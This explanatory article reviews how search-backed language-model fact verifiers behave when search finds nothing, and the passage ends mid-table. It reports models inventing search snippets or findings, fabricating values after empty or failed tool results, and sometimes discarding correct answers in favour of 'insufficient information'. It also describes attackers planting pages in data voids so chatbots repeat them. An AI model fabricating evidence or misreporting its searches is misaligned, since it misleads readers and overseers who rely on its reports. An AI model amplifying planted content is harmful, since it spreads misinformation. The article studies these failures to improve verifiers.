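# Can language-model fact verifiers be trusted when search finds nothing and they rely on their own knowledge?

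## How a search-backed fact verifier works and what it can do when search finds nothing

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether statements are true. Most current systems combine a search engine with a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to answer questions and write prose. The search engine looks for documents relevant to a statement, and the model, called the verifier, reads them and returns a verdict. Researchers have built such systems to check political claims, financial rumours, scientific findings and the output of other language models.

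A verifier can return a verdict without any documents because its language model learned many facts in training. These facts are called parametric knowledge, after the parameters (numerical weights) that training adjusts, or simply memory. When a search returns no documents, which is called an empty result, the system's designer can have the verifier abstain, meaning that it declines to call the claim true or false, or decide from memory. Deciding from memory when search finds nothing usable is called memory fallback. It produces more verdicts than abstaining, but it is risky because the memory may contain the same mistake as the claim.

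### From a text to a verdict

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Aldersby, a small English village invented for this example, and gets this answer: "A flood damaged Aldersby's only footbridge in February 2014. The parish council reopened it that October, after repairs that cost £38,000." *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) describes a system for checking such text, and its stages are fairly typical.

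First, a language model splits the text into atomic claims, a practice that the 2023 scoring method FActScore helped to establish. An atomic claim is a short statement that makes one checkable assertion and can be understood without its source text. The Aldersby answer yields three: a flood damaged the footbridge in Aldersby in February 2014; the parish council reopened the Aldersby footbridge in October 2014; the 2014 repairs to the Aldersby footbridge cost £38,000. The third has to name the bridge because a search for "repairs cost £38,000" would return nothing useful.

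The model then writes search queries. FactSearch uses two per claim to lower the risk that a single wording finds evidence for only one side. For the repair bill, these might be "Aldersby footbridge repair cost 2014" and "Aldersby parish council footbridge £38,000". The system sends the queries to a locally hosted tool that pools results from several public search engines, then keeps text snippets from the returned pages.

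*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separates search control, which means deciding what to search for and whether to search again, from selection, which means choosing the passages the verifier may read (at most eight in the paper's set-up). A search can therefore find a relevant page that never reaches the verifier.

The verifier reads the claim and its evidence packet, then returns a label and an explanation. The last step is to combine the results. FactSearch reports the share of claims that it labels factual. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, has a stricter rule for combining the answers to several questions about one claim. The claim is false if any answer is "false", unknown if there is no "false" but at least one "unknown", and true only if every answer is "true".

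Suppose a regional news site covered the flood and the reopening, so the first two Aldersby claims pass, but both queries about the repair bill return nothing.

### Why the search came back empty

At least six different situations could lie behind that blank.

- The claim is false and nobody wrote about it. People rarely publish denials that a village footbridge cost £38,000.
- The claim is true but undocumented, or the only record is a set of parish minutes in a filing cabinet. Fang and Mackenzie warn of incomplete evidence in "domains with limited online visibility".
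- The event is too recent for search engines to have indexed anything. (This could not explain a bill from 2014, but it is a common problem with news.)
- The query was bad. The one relevant page may call the bridge "the Beck Lane crossing".
- The search tool failed, through a rate limit, a timeout or a network fault.
- The system threw the pages away. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, remove every search result dated after the claim and every result without a date that their software can establish. They also block fact-checking sites, so that their system cannot simply copy a professional verdict. These are sensible rules for a fair test, but an undated page on the parish website would vanish under them.

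When search finds nothing, the verifier receives the same input whatever the reason. Araya and Liao (2025) publish the prompt used in *FinVet*, a system for checking financial claims. It has a slot for evidence, which the software fills with the words "No retrieved evidence available" if there is none. The prompt would contain the same line whether the claim was about a village with no newspaper or the search index had failed to load.

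The software around the model often has more information than this. During training, Wang and colleagues mark tool calls that failed because of timeouts, network faults or unavailable pages, so that the model does not learn from failures it did not cause. A pipeline could pass a similar mark to the verifier when it judges a claim. The mark would show whether a search had failed or finished, but it would not distinguish a false claim from a true one that nobody recorded.

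How far should a blank lower anyone's confidence in the claim? It depends on how often true claims of the same sort leave a trace. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the blank = odds before × P(blank if true) / P(blank if false).

The numbers in these examples are invented but plausible. For claims about village repair bills, a search might find nothing for 95% of true claims and 99% of false ones. The ratio of those rates is 0.96, so finding nothing lowers a claim's probability from 50% to 49%. For a claim that an earthquake flattened Tokyo last year, the rates might be 1% if the claim is true and 99% if it is false, so finding nothing lowers its probability from 50% to about 1%. If the search tool is down, every search finds nothing, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the probability doesn't change.

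Whether a search finds evidence also depends on where and when the system looks. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, has a "NoInfo" label for claims that its collection of abstracts neither supports nor refutes. Wang and colleagues left those claims out of their tests, reasoning that the open web might well contain the evidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) ran the same web searches about three months apart and compared the top three pages. The average overlap was 0.47 for one set of questions and 0.40 for another, where 1 means the same three pages and 0.5 means two pages in common.

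### Four policies for the blank

When search finds nothing useful, a verifier can answer from the language model's memory. If FinVet's search of a store of financial claims returns no documents, or only weakly related ones, a language model analyses the claim by playing several expert roles, and the system records the source of the verdict as "Parametric Knowledge". The prompt is slightly inconsistent, because it limits the model to citing the claim and the retrieved evidence but a few lines later allows a verdict from "logic/known facts" when there is no retrieval.

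The label on a memory verdict is accurate, but it doesn't make the system less likely to choose that verdict. FinVet runs three pipelines in parallel and, unless one of them finds a published fact-check, takes the verdict with the highest confidence score. A verdict copied from a closely matching document is scored by textual similarity, which can be as low as 0.6. A verdict from memory is scored by the model's own confidence rating, so one rated 0.9 can be chosen over a verdict from a document.

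The fallback greatly improved accuracy on FinVet's test claims, with a small loss of precision. Looking up published fact-checks alone gave 49% accuracy and a precision of 0.84. When a language model answered the claims for which the lookup found nothing, accuracy rose to 76% and precision fell to 0.78. But the test claims all came with expert-verified labels and supporting evidence, so somebody had already examined and documented them. The Aldersby repair bill is a different sort of claim, and the gain may not carry over to it.

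Some designs permit a milder reliance on the model's own knowledge. Badshah and colleagues give a judge search results and instruct it, "If the search results are inconclusive, use your best judgment."

The verifier can answer "unknown", which datasets label "not enough information" or "not enough evidence". The prompt in *DailyReport* requires support from online material and rules out judgements based solely on existing knowledge. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) set a slightly stricter rule. They gave three small open models 2,035 scientific claims, each with five sentences from a source document, and told the models to use only those sentences and no outside knowledge. The models were to answer "Support" if the sentences clearly supported the claim, "Contradict" if they clearly contradicted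 it, and "Not Enough Evidence" otherwise.

The instruction can make models too cautious, and they do not follow it perfectly. Qwen3 8B, the best of the three on the study's main measure, answered "Not Enough Evidence" for 289 of the 858 claims that the evidence supported. It answered "Support" for only 35 of the 1,025 claims that lacked evidence, whereas Mistral 7B did so for 179 under the same prompt. We cannot tell from these counts whether Mistral relied on memory or misread the sentences it was given. Even the claims that lacked evidence came with five sentences, so the study tells us more about weak evidence than about searches that return nothing.

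**A verifier can count the claim as unsupported.** SAFE, a fact-checking system from 2024, runs a fixed number of searches and then, according to *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), checks whether the retrieved evidence supports the claim. A claim with no evidence fails this check, as does a claim that the evidence refutes. Having only two labels also pushes a system toward this choice. FactSearch must label every claim "factual" or "not factual", and Fang and Mackenzie give no separate rule for an empty result, but they favor strictness in general. Their system tends to mark a claim as not factual when sources conflict, and they consider rejecting a true claim less harmful than accepting a fabricated one.

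That preference is defensible if a person reviews each rejected claim afterwards. It works less well if the label goes straight to a reader, who will wrongly take "not factual" to mean that somebody found evidence against the £38,000 figure.

**The verifier can search again.** OpenFC trains a small model to choose, after each result, whether to write a new query, open a page or stop with a verdict. The model can make up to 30 tool calls per claim. For the Aldersby claim, it could drop the price from the query, try the parish council's website or look for the contractor.

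Persistence alone does not seem to be what helps. Across six benchmarks the fully trained model averaged 70.4% accuracy with about 9 calls per claim. An earlier training stage of the same model made about 10 calls and reached 57.7%, and a larger rival made more than 17 and reached 60.5%. One visible difference is in the queries. On a set of numerical claims, the earlier stage repeated a previous query word for word 8.3% of the time, and the final model did so 0.2% of the time. (Training changed other behaviour too, so the repeats cannot account for the whole gain.)

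Searching again helps when the query was poor or the fault was temporary, but it cannot find a document that does not exist, so every search-backed verifier needs a rule for what to return when it stops searching. OpenFC can return "not enough information", which Wang and colleagues define as insufficient evidence and explicitly not as a sign that the claim is false. FIRE decides at each step whether to give a verdict or search again, but must answer true or false when it reaches its limit.

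### Datasets and measures

*FEVER* (2018), one of two datasets that recur in the experiments on these policies, tests claims against Wikipedia. According to *CFEVER* (2024), which describes a Chinese counterpart, FEVER contains 185,445 claims. Annotators made them by rewriting sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, and labelled each one "Supports", "Refutes" or "Not Enough Information". Popular Wikipedia pages are close to the best case for a model's memory, since developers routinely train on Wikipedia. A good score on FEVER from memory is therefore weak evidence that a model can check claims about obscure subjects, such as village footbridges.

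*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined, each paired with questions and answers based on web evidence. Each claim is labelled "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence", or "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking". The dataset also includes about 1,000 web articles per claim, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025), so researchers can test systems without live search. Annotators agreed on the verdicts with a kappa of 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they disagreed about a fair number of the labels. Only 282 of the 3,068 training claims are labelled "not enough evidence", while 1,743 are labelled "refuted".

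Accuracy is the share of all tested claims on which the verdict matches the reference label. It can make a useless system look better than it is, since a program that called every AVeriTeC training claim "refuted" would score 57%. Coverage is the share of claims on which the verifier gives a verdict instead of abstaining. Accuracy and coverage should be read together. For example, a verifier that answers 40 claims out of 100 and gets 36 right has 40% coverage and is 90% accurate on the claims it answered, but only 36% accurate if every abstention counts as an error.

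The third common measure, ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), suits verifiers that return a score instead of a label. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that works from memory and scores "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" at 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the scores, so even when it is excellent, users can't use it to choose the score below which the verifier should answer "unknown".

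## Why a model's memory is a weak check on a model's claim

Suppose the search for the £38,000 repair bill returns nothing, so the verifier consults its memory and answers "true". The value of that answer depends on three numbers: p, the share of such claims that are true; s, the chance that the verifier endorses a true claim; and f, the chance that it endorses a false one. By Bayes' rule, an endorsed claim is true with probability

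ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, 800 of them true, and a verifier endorses 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. These numbers are invented, as are the later values of p, s and f. The verifier endorses 720 true claims and 40 false ones, so about 95% of its endorsements are right. That improves on the 80% a reader would get by believing every claim.

If the verifier shares many of the chatbot's errors, f might be 0.7 instead. It still endorses 720 true claims but now also endorses 140 false ones, so 84% of its endorsements are right, only four percentage points more than without the check. When f equals s, the check adds nothing. If both are 0.9, the verifier endorses 720 true claims and 180 false ones, and the share that is right stays at 80%.

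Rejections also become less reliable as f rises. When f is 0.2, the verifier rejects 80 true claims and 160 false ones, so a rejected claim is probably false. When f is 0.7, it still rejects 80 true claims but only 60 false ones, so a rejected claim is more likely to be true than false.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same arithmetic to define "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that were correct before the check. They recommend this measure over a verifier's accuracy. The two verifiers in the example have gains of about 15 and 4 percentage points. A program that endorsed every claim would have zero gain, yet it would be more accurate than the verifier with f at 0.7, judging 800 of the 1,000 claims correctly instead of 780.

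### How shared errors raise f

To see where a figure like 0.7 could come from, split the false claims into those where the verifier has learned the same error as the chatbot and those where it hasn't. Say the first group makes up a share c of the false claims and the verifier endorses all of it, while it endorses the rest at some ordinary rate f₀. Then

f = c + (1 − c)f₀.

With f₀ at 0.2, f reaches 0.7 when c is about 0.63. Two models can overlap that much without being identical, because developers train on much of the same public text. If a local-history page misprinted an £83,000 bill as £38,000, the chatbot and the verifier could both have learned the misprint, and their agreement would rest on that one page. Studies have measured substantial overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap among accurate models and among models from the same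 developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The two models can also share an error that doesn't appear on any page. The chatbot may have made up the figure because it fit the sentence, and the verifier may rate it as likely for much the same reason.

So f depends on who wrote the false claims as well as on the verifier. A verifier might have an f of 0.2 on FEVER's human-written false claims and 0.7 on false claims from a chatbot trained similarly to the verifier. A designer therefore can't tell from a good benchmark score what f will be in use.

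Facts are also hard to check from memory. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks and found larger gains from verification in mathematics and logic than in tasks that rely mostly on knowledge. A finished Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking what a parish council paid for a repair takes essentially the same knowledge as answering the question. A verifier that lacks this knowledge is no better able to judge the answer than the chatbot that gave it.

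### Empty results gather on obscure and new claims

A system with memory fallback uses memory only for the claims that search can't settle. Because search handles the claims that people have written about, the rest tend to involve rare, local or very recent facts, and models tend to recall rare facts less well.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how quickly written coverage declines. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. A second model then compared claims from a sample of articles with Wikipedia. One link away from Bush, Wikipedia covered every sampled subject and neither supported nor refuted 4% of the claims, though that figure comes from only ten articles. Six links away, it covered 51% of the subjects and left 43% of the claims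 about those subjects undecided. Most of these claims were undecided because the Wikipedia page didn't mention them. The subjects with no Wikipedia page are closer to the case where search finds nothing. For 28% of them, a search of 133 vetted websites found nothing usable.

For claims like these, s and f are probably closer together. A verifier that has learned nothing about Aldersby can judge the claim only by how plausible it sounds, and a bill of £38,000 sounds about as plausible as one of £31,000. The same is true of claims about events after the verifier's training ended.

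The share of true claims is probably lower as well, because the chatbot that wrote the claims had little text to learn from on these subjects. In most areas, searches also find nothing more often for false claims than for true ones. The table keeps s at 0.9 and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of claims that are true (p) | Endorsed claims that are true, f = 0.2 | Endorsed claims that are true, f = 0.7 |
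|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 13% |

When p is 0.5 and many errors are shared, an endorsement from memory is only slightly better than a coin toss. The verifier would also have to be much stricter to make up for the lower p. For 95% of its endorsements to be right, f can be as high as 0.19 when p is 0.8, but must stay below 0.05 when p is 0.5.

The bottom row is fairly realistic for some uses. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, collected 20,274 verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact examined in 2021 were correct. Fact-checkers deliberately pick suspicious claims, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary text, but a tool that serves fact-checkers would face a similar one.

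### When silence counts against a claim

Whatever the verifier remembers, a blank is strong evidence against a claim only when a true claim would have left traces, as with the Tokyo earthquake. For claims that a cabinet minister has resigned, a search might find nothing for 2% of true claims and 30% of false ones, since the other false claims would bring up pages about the minister. If belief again starts at p = 0.8, the odds rule for blanks lowers it to 21%. For claims about small-town council decisions, the rates might be 60% and 80%, which would lower belief only to 75%.

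Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever two conditions hold: somebody looked, and the evidence was more likely to turn up if the hypothesis was true. For example, fresh snow without bear tracks is evidence that no bear came by. A search that timed out fails the first condition. Bertrand Russell's imagined teapot orbiting the Sun fails the second, as Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) point out in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*. The teapot is too small for anyone to see, so we would have no evidence of it whether or not it was there.

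Young and colleagues also describe cases where silence supports a claim. If a spouse accused of an affair says nothing, that is evidence of the affair, because an innocent spouse would usually deny it. A verifier could face a similar case if the subject of a false accusation would normally publish a denial. The effect of a blank search again depends on how often it occurs for true and for false claims, and here it occurs more often for true ones.

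Historians have the same trouble when a chronicle doesn't mention an event. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, describes a method by the philosopher Timothy McGrew that multiplies three chances: that the author noticed the event, that the author recorded it, and that the record survived and came to historians' attention. If each is 90%, the silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 67%, that probability stays below 60%.

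A web search finds evidence of a true claim only after perhaps four steps. Somebody has to notice the fact, write it down and put it where a search engine will index it, and then the query has to find it. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the search finds nothing for 59% of true claims, which is roughly the rate in the council example, even though no single step is unlikely. To bring the rate down to 2%, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

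Searches on false claims often find nothing because nobody refutes a claim before it has circulated. Glockner and colleagues cite a rumour that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers took it up, nobody had written that vaccine production would spare the sharks. The researchers then examined how the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false claims. In 20 cases, the fact-checkers had found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In five, they rejected the claim because no trusted evidence supported it. In 49, they traced the claim to its source and showed that the source was unreliable or didn't support it.

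A typical search-backed verifier can't trace a claim to its source, because it receives an atomic claim with the surrounding text already removed. One claim in the study put illiteracy at 90% among rural women in Morocco and 55% among all women. No comparable statistics existed, although the claim looks like one that official statistics would settle. The fact-checkers refuted it by finding that it relied on a ten-year-old document from the US aid agency. A verifier given only the sentence would have had no search results, only whatever its model had learned about literacy in Morocco.

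Some researchers would act on a lack of evidence even where traces are unlikely to survive. Fossil hunters once concluded that the coelacanth, a fish, had died out in the Cretaceous period, but in 1938 somebody caught a live one. Brewer discusses that mistake in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* but still defends geologists who treat missing rocks as evidence, because doing so pushes them to test their assumptions, such as whether the rocks would have survived. That gives a fact-checker good reason to run another search or ask where the parish keeps its accounts, but little support for telling a reader that a claim is false.

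An endorsement from memory after a blank does little to change these results. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.7, it multiplies the odds by about 1.29. The council claim goes from 75% to 79%, just short of where it started, and the minister's resignation goes from 21% to 26%. Even this is probably generous, since it treats the blank and the memory error as independent, and an obscure subject makes both more likely. (A designer who has measured p on claims that came back empty shouldn't also adjust for the blank, because that p already includes it.)

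### Gaps that people exploit or create

The calculations so far assume that gaps in the record arise by accident. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018 for search queries that turn up few or no results. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd describe how manipulators exploit these voids, which they call a security vulnerability.

Someone who wants a false claim to pass can choose one that has no trace online. Suppose a verifier normally gets 100 claims for which search finds nothing, and half are true. If it endorses 90% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, 56% of its endorsements are right. If someone adds 50 false claims chosen this way, the figure drops to 39%. It would drop further if they also chose claims that language models tend to accept. Tests run before these claims were added would miss the problem, because the verifier itself hasn't changed.

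People can also keep evidence from reaching the search. Stephens imagines sharing a cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. Once we know about the friend, we can't learn anything about bears from clean snow. Likewise, if someone suppressed records of true resignations until searches found nothing for 30% of those claims, true and false claims would have the same blank rate, and belief should stay at 80%. A system that still used the old rate of 2% would lower it to 21% and wrongly doubt a true claim. Hiding pages that refute false claims makes blanks more common among those claims, so a blank should make us more suspicious, but a verifier that falls back on memory may endorse the claim instead.

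A manipulator can instead fill the void with a published page, so that the search no longer comes back empty. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) placed made-up content in 56 voids and asked three web-searching chatbots about them. The content or a link to it appeared in 31% of 504 answers. Of the answers that cited or used the content, 73% carried no warning. Breaking news was the most exposed category. The researchers found no large effect from the choice of chatbot or from asking in a sceptical tone, although sceptical questions drew more warnings. A rule for empty results, such as abstaining when there is no evidence, therefore doesn't protect a fact verifier once somebody has written a page for the search to find.

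Search engines don't reliably warn about data voids either. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found some that carried no warning banner on Google and suggests that other search engines may do worse.

It is less clear how often people do this on purpose. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) audited 416 answers from four chatbots to prompts based on Kremlin-linked disinformation. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% referred to sites in the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, nearly always when the prompt asked about narrow details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The study concludes that a shortage of credible pages explains these references better than a deliberate campaign to influence chatbots, though it allows that people can create voids artificially. A Lawfare article puts more weight on intent and describes false stories that spread across fringe outlets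 until AI systems repeat them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids.

These findings are compatible. Guerra and colleagues measured what happens when somebody tries, and the audit measured how often false claims got through on 13 prompts on one day in 2025. In both, the weak spot is specific claims about poorly covered subjects, which are also the claims a verifier is most likely to have to check from memory.

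### What memory might hold that a search misses

The best argument for letting a verifier fall back on memory is that the model has learned from far more text than it reads in a search. It may read only a handful of passages, but its training may have included books, pages that have since disappeared, and the one article that calls the Aldersby footbridge "the Beck Lane crossing". If the model remembers the fact and the search missed it because of a bad query, a verifier that abstains misses a chance to answer correctly.

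Saeed and Razniewski's results give this argument some support. Wikipedia refuted no more than 2% of GPT-5-mini's claims, even as the subjects became rarer. They took this as a sign that the model was still mostly right, even where there was no evidence to check its claims against.

The numbers don't show whether that is true. Among the claims six links from Vannevar Bush, Wikipedia supported 56%, refuted 1% and left 43% undecided. The model's accuracy on these claims could therefore be anywhere from 56%, if all the undecided claims are false, to 99%, if they are all true. The low refutation rate doesn't narrow this range much, because there is rarely a page that contradicts an invented detail about an obscure person.

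The argument is much stronger when the search returns nothing for a reason unrelated to the claim. If the search tool times out on "The Danube flows through Budapest", the verifier can very likely judge the claim correctly from memory because the subject is well documented. Timeouts affect famous and obscure claims alike, so p is the same as for the whole set, and the top row of the table applies instead of the middle one.

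It also helps if the verifier's memory differs from the memory behind the claim. Saeed and Razniewski started three model families from the same subject and had each write about 120,000 articles. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. The subjects a model writes about only loosely indicate what it has learned, but the result suggests that models differ most on rare subjects, where a second memory would be most useful. A verifier from another family might catch some errors that a copy of the chatbot would repeat, provided the verifier has learned something about Aldersby.

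## Experiments with empty, irrelevant and ignored search results

Few researchers have measured what a verifier does when its search returns nothing. The closest study is *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025), in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, checked news stories it had written itself. The writer and the verifier are especially likely to share errors when they are the same model.

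### GPT-4o and the empty list

The 47 stories came from prompts that contained deliberate errors. One prompt asked for a report on Aryna Sabalenka winning the Australian Open final on January 20, 2024, a week before the final was played. Yao and colleagues split the stories by hand into 697 atomic claims and checked each claim themselves, finding 165 true and 532 false. GPT-4o then judged every claim twice, once using only its own knowledge and once with the top Google results for the claim's wording. Google returned no results for 114 of the claims.

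| | Claims | Right | Right, with faulty reasons | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 697 | 344 | 5 | 33 | 315 |
| Search found something | 583 | 424 | 5 | 82 | 72 |
| Search found nothing | 114 | 58 | 6 | 10 | 40 |

The blank didn't stop GPT-4o from answering. It gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims, or 65%, whereas without any search it gave one on 55% of the full set. Ten of the 74 verdicts were wrong, an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 16.0% when the search had found something. (The published table prints the ten errors as 0.9% of the 114 claims, but the correct figure is 8.8%.)

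GPT-4o did slightly better without search results than with them, but the difference probably means very little. With 74 verdicts, the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 23%. About three quarters of all the claims were false, so a program that answered "false" whenever the search results were empty would also score well. It would have done at least as well as GPT-4o if 13.5% or fewer of those 74 claims were true. Yao and colleagues don't report how many of the 114 claims were true, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o recognised false claims or just tended to answer "false".

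The totals for all 697 claims suggest that search made GPT-4o somewhat more inclined to call claims false. With search on, it correctly rejected 381 false claims, up from 206. But it correctly accepted only 112 true claims, down from 143, and called 24 true claims false, up from 4. Most of these claims did have search results, so the totals are only weak evidence of what GPT-4o does when search finds nothing.

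Yao and colleagues suspect that the wording of the prompt led the model to guess "false". The prompt introduced Google's results with the line "Here are the related search snippets", then asked whether the claim was accurate or false. An empty list after that line might suggest that no evidence supports the claim. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because the prompt for the run without search was worded differently throughout and the paper doesn't show how GPT-4o judged the same 114 claims from memory.

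They also object to such guesses even when the guesses are right, because a fact-checking system depends on its credibility, and they would rather send these claims to a person. GPT-4o's explanations partly support this objection. Of its 64 correct verdicts when the search had found nothing, 6 had faulty reasons, compared with 5 of 429 when it had found something. One of the errors concerned a message in which the basketball player Russell Westbrook supposedly congratulated "PG" on his career. GPT-4o called the claim false, cited "the provided snippets" for a retirement announcement by Paul George although there were no snippets, and finished by calling the claim accurate. An invented source like this makes it harder for a reader to know to discount the verdict.

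### Telling the model that the search failed

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o, using questions instead of claims. They chose 557 questions that Wikipedia can answer and deleted the articles containing the answers from their search index, so a right answer could come only from the model's memory. They then varied what the search tool returned: the closest irrelevant passages, an empty list, a short explanation that it had found no reliable results, or that explanation plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown".

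The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model abstained. The first figure in each cell is for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the second is for HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two articles.

| Model | Irrelevant passages | Empty list | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 15 / 12 | 86 / 97 | 91 / 97 | 95 / 99 |
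| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 / 41 | 25 / 72 | 34 / 80 | 70 / 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 / 2 | not run | 3 / 5 | 5 / 7 |

Qwen3 8B, a small open model, abstained on most questions when the search tool returned just an empty list. Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, often kept answering questions from the Natural Questions dataset until the tool's message suggested answering "unknown". Anthropic's larger models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, answered almost every question whatever the tool returned. A designer who tests a pipeline with a small model and then switches to a larger one could therefore turn a system that abstains into one that answers from memory.

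When Opus 5.5 answered from memory after the explanation, it was right on 46% of Natural Questions and wrong on 46%. On HotpotQA it was right on 43% and wrong on 47%. The scoring relies on matching strings, so it counts some right answers as wrong. Even with the articles back in the index, Opus scored only 54% and 58%, so losing them lowered its accuracy by 8 and 15 percentage points. This is decent evidence for letting a strong model use its memory on facts that Wikipedia covers, but much weaker evidence for doing so on facts like the Aldersby repair bill.

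Sonnet and Opus responded more to the system prompt than to the tool. In a test where the tool returned irrelevant passages, the researchers added a sentence to the system prompt requiring "unknown" if the results held no supporting evidence. Opus then abstained on about a fifth of the questions, but most of the answers it gave up were right. On Natural Questions, right answers fell from 42% to 22%, while wrong answers fell only from 53% to 51%. On HotpotQA, right answers fell by 12 points and wrong ones by 6. Sonnet's abstentions removed slightly more wrong answers than right ones. An abstention rule that leaves nearly all the errors in place doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable, though losing unsupported right answers may be acceptable for a fact verifier, since the rule is meant to exclude them.

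Search-R1, a smaller model trained specifically to search, did worse than any of these. Its training rewarded only answers that exactly matched the reference, and never rewarded "unknown". After the explanation, it abstained on less than 1% of questions. In 72% of its wrong answers, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned, much like GPT-4o's snippets about Westbrook. In one run, after four consecutive notices that the search had failed, it wrote that it had "found out" who Laertes' father was.

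An explicit failure signal works much better on tasks about data in internal systems. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models 1,024 such tasks in which the tool call never returned usable data. When the tool reported an error, the models never made up a value. When it reported "ok" but the value was empty, corrupted or otherwise unusable, the rate of dishonest answers reached 45.3%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that required the model to state before answering whether retrieval had succeeded cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%.

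These results probably differ from those of Chandradevan and colleagues because of what the models had learned in training. A model is unlikely to have learned what a company's internal database contains, so once it detects the failure it has no other basis for an answer. Opus 5.5, however, had learned a good deal of Wikipedia. The status line would be easy to add to a fact verifier and would at least stop a reader from thinking that a search had found something, but the Opus results suggest that it wouldn't reliably stop the model from giving a verdict.

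Agents can also mistake an empty result for evidence that nothing exists. In *SilentProbe* (2026), agents queried live data services, and 94 of 192 runs ended with a response containing no rows, often because an agent had filtered by a term that the service didn't use. In 41% of these cases, agents wrongly reported that nothing existed, and in 12% they made up a figure. One model told the user that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", a number from its memory. Agents tried a different term in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those attempts succeeded.

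A fact verifier that treats an empty search result as evidence against a claim could call a true claim false just because the query was bad. If a designer stops the verifier from falling back on its own memory but lets it treat empty results as refutations, its verdicts in these cases will still be unsupported.

Abstaining can also discard correct answers. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model had recalled the correct answer but replaced it with "insufficient information" when a tool returned nothing.

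### When the results are irrelevant

Empty results are fairly unusual. Google returned something for 84% of the claims in the GPT-4o test, and many search tools return the nearest passages even when the match is poor. Yao and colleagues attributed 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts in the run with search to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to empty results. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a claim that the pianist Bruce Liu had played Chopin's first concerto in a competition final, because a snippet listed him playing the second.

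*Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (Guan, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) found that irrelevant text can reduce accuracy below what a model achieves with no text. ChatGPT judged 1,000 claims from FEVER and got 82.0% right with no evidence, 94.4% with the right passage and only 61.5% with ten random passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy was still 91.5% when the right passage was mixed in with random ones, so the large drop occurred only when all the text was irrelevant.

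The prompt made this worse by allowing only a yes or no answer. If a model reads ten passages about other subjects and interprets the question as "do these support the claim?", "no" is a reasonable answer, but it counts as an error whenever the claim is true. Since 52% of the claims were true, a program that always answered "yes" would have scored within ten points of ChatGPT. We can't tell how many errors came from real confusion and how many from the lack of an "unknown" option.

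Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran a similar comparison with Claude Opus 4.8. They used the passages that a simple keyword search ranked highest, which are usually closer to the subject than random passages but often useless. They tested 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, a dataset of social-media claims about the climate, keeping the prompt the same and varying only the evidence. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

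| Model and dataset | No evidence | Random or poorly retrieved evidence | Right evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, FEVER | 82.0 | 61.5 | 94.4 |
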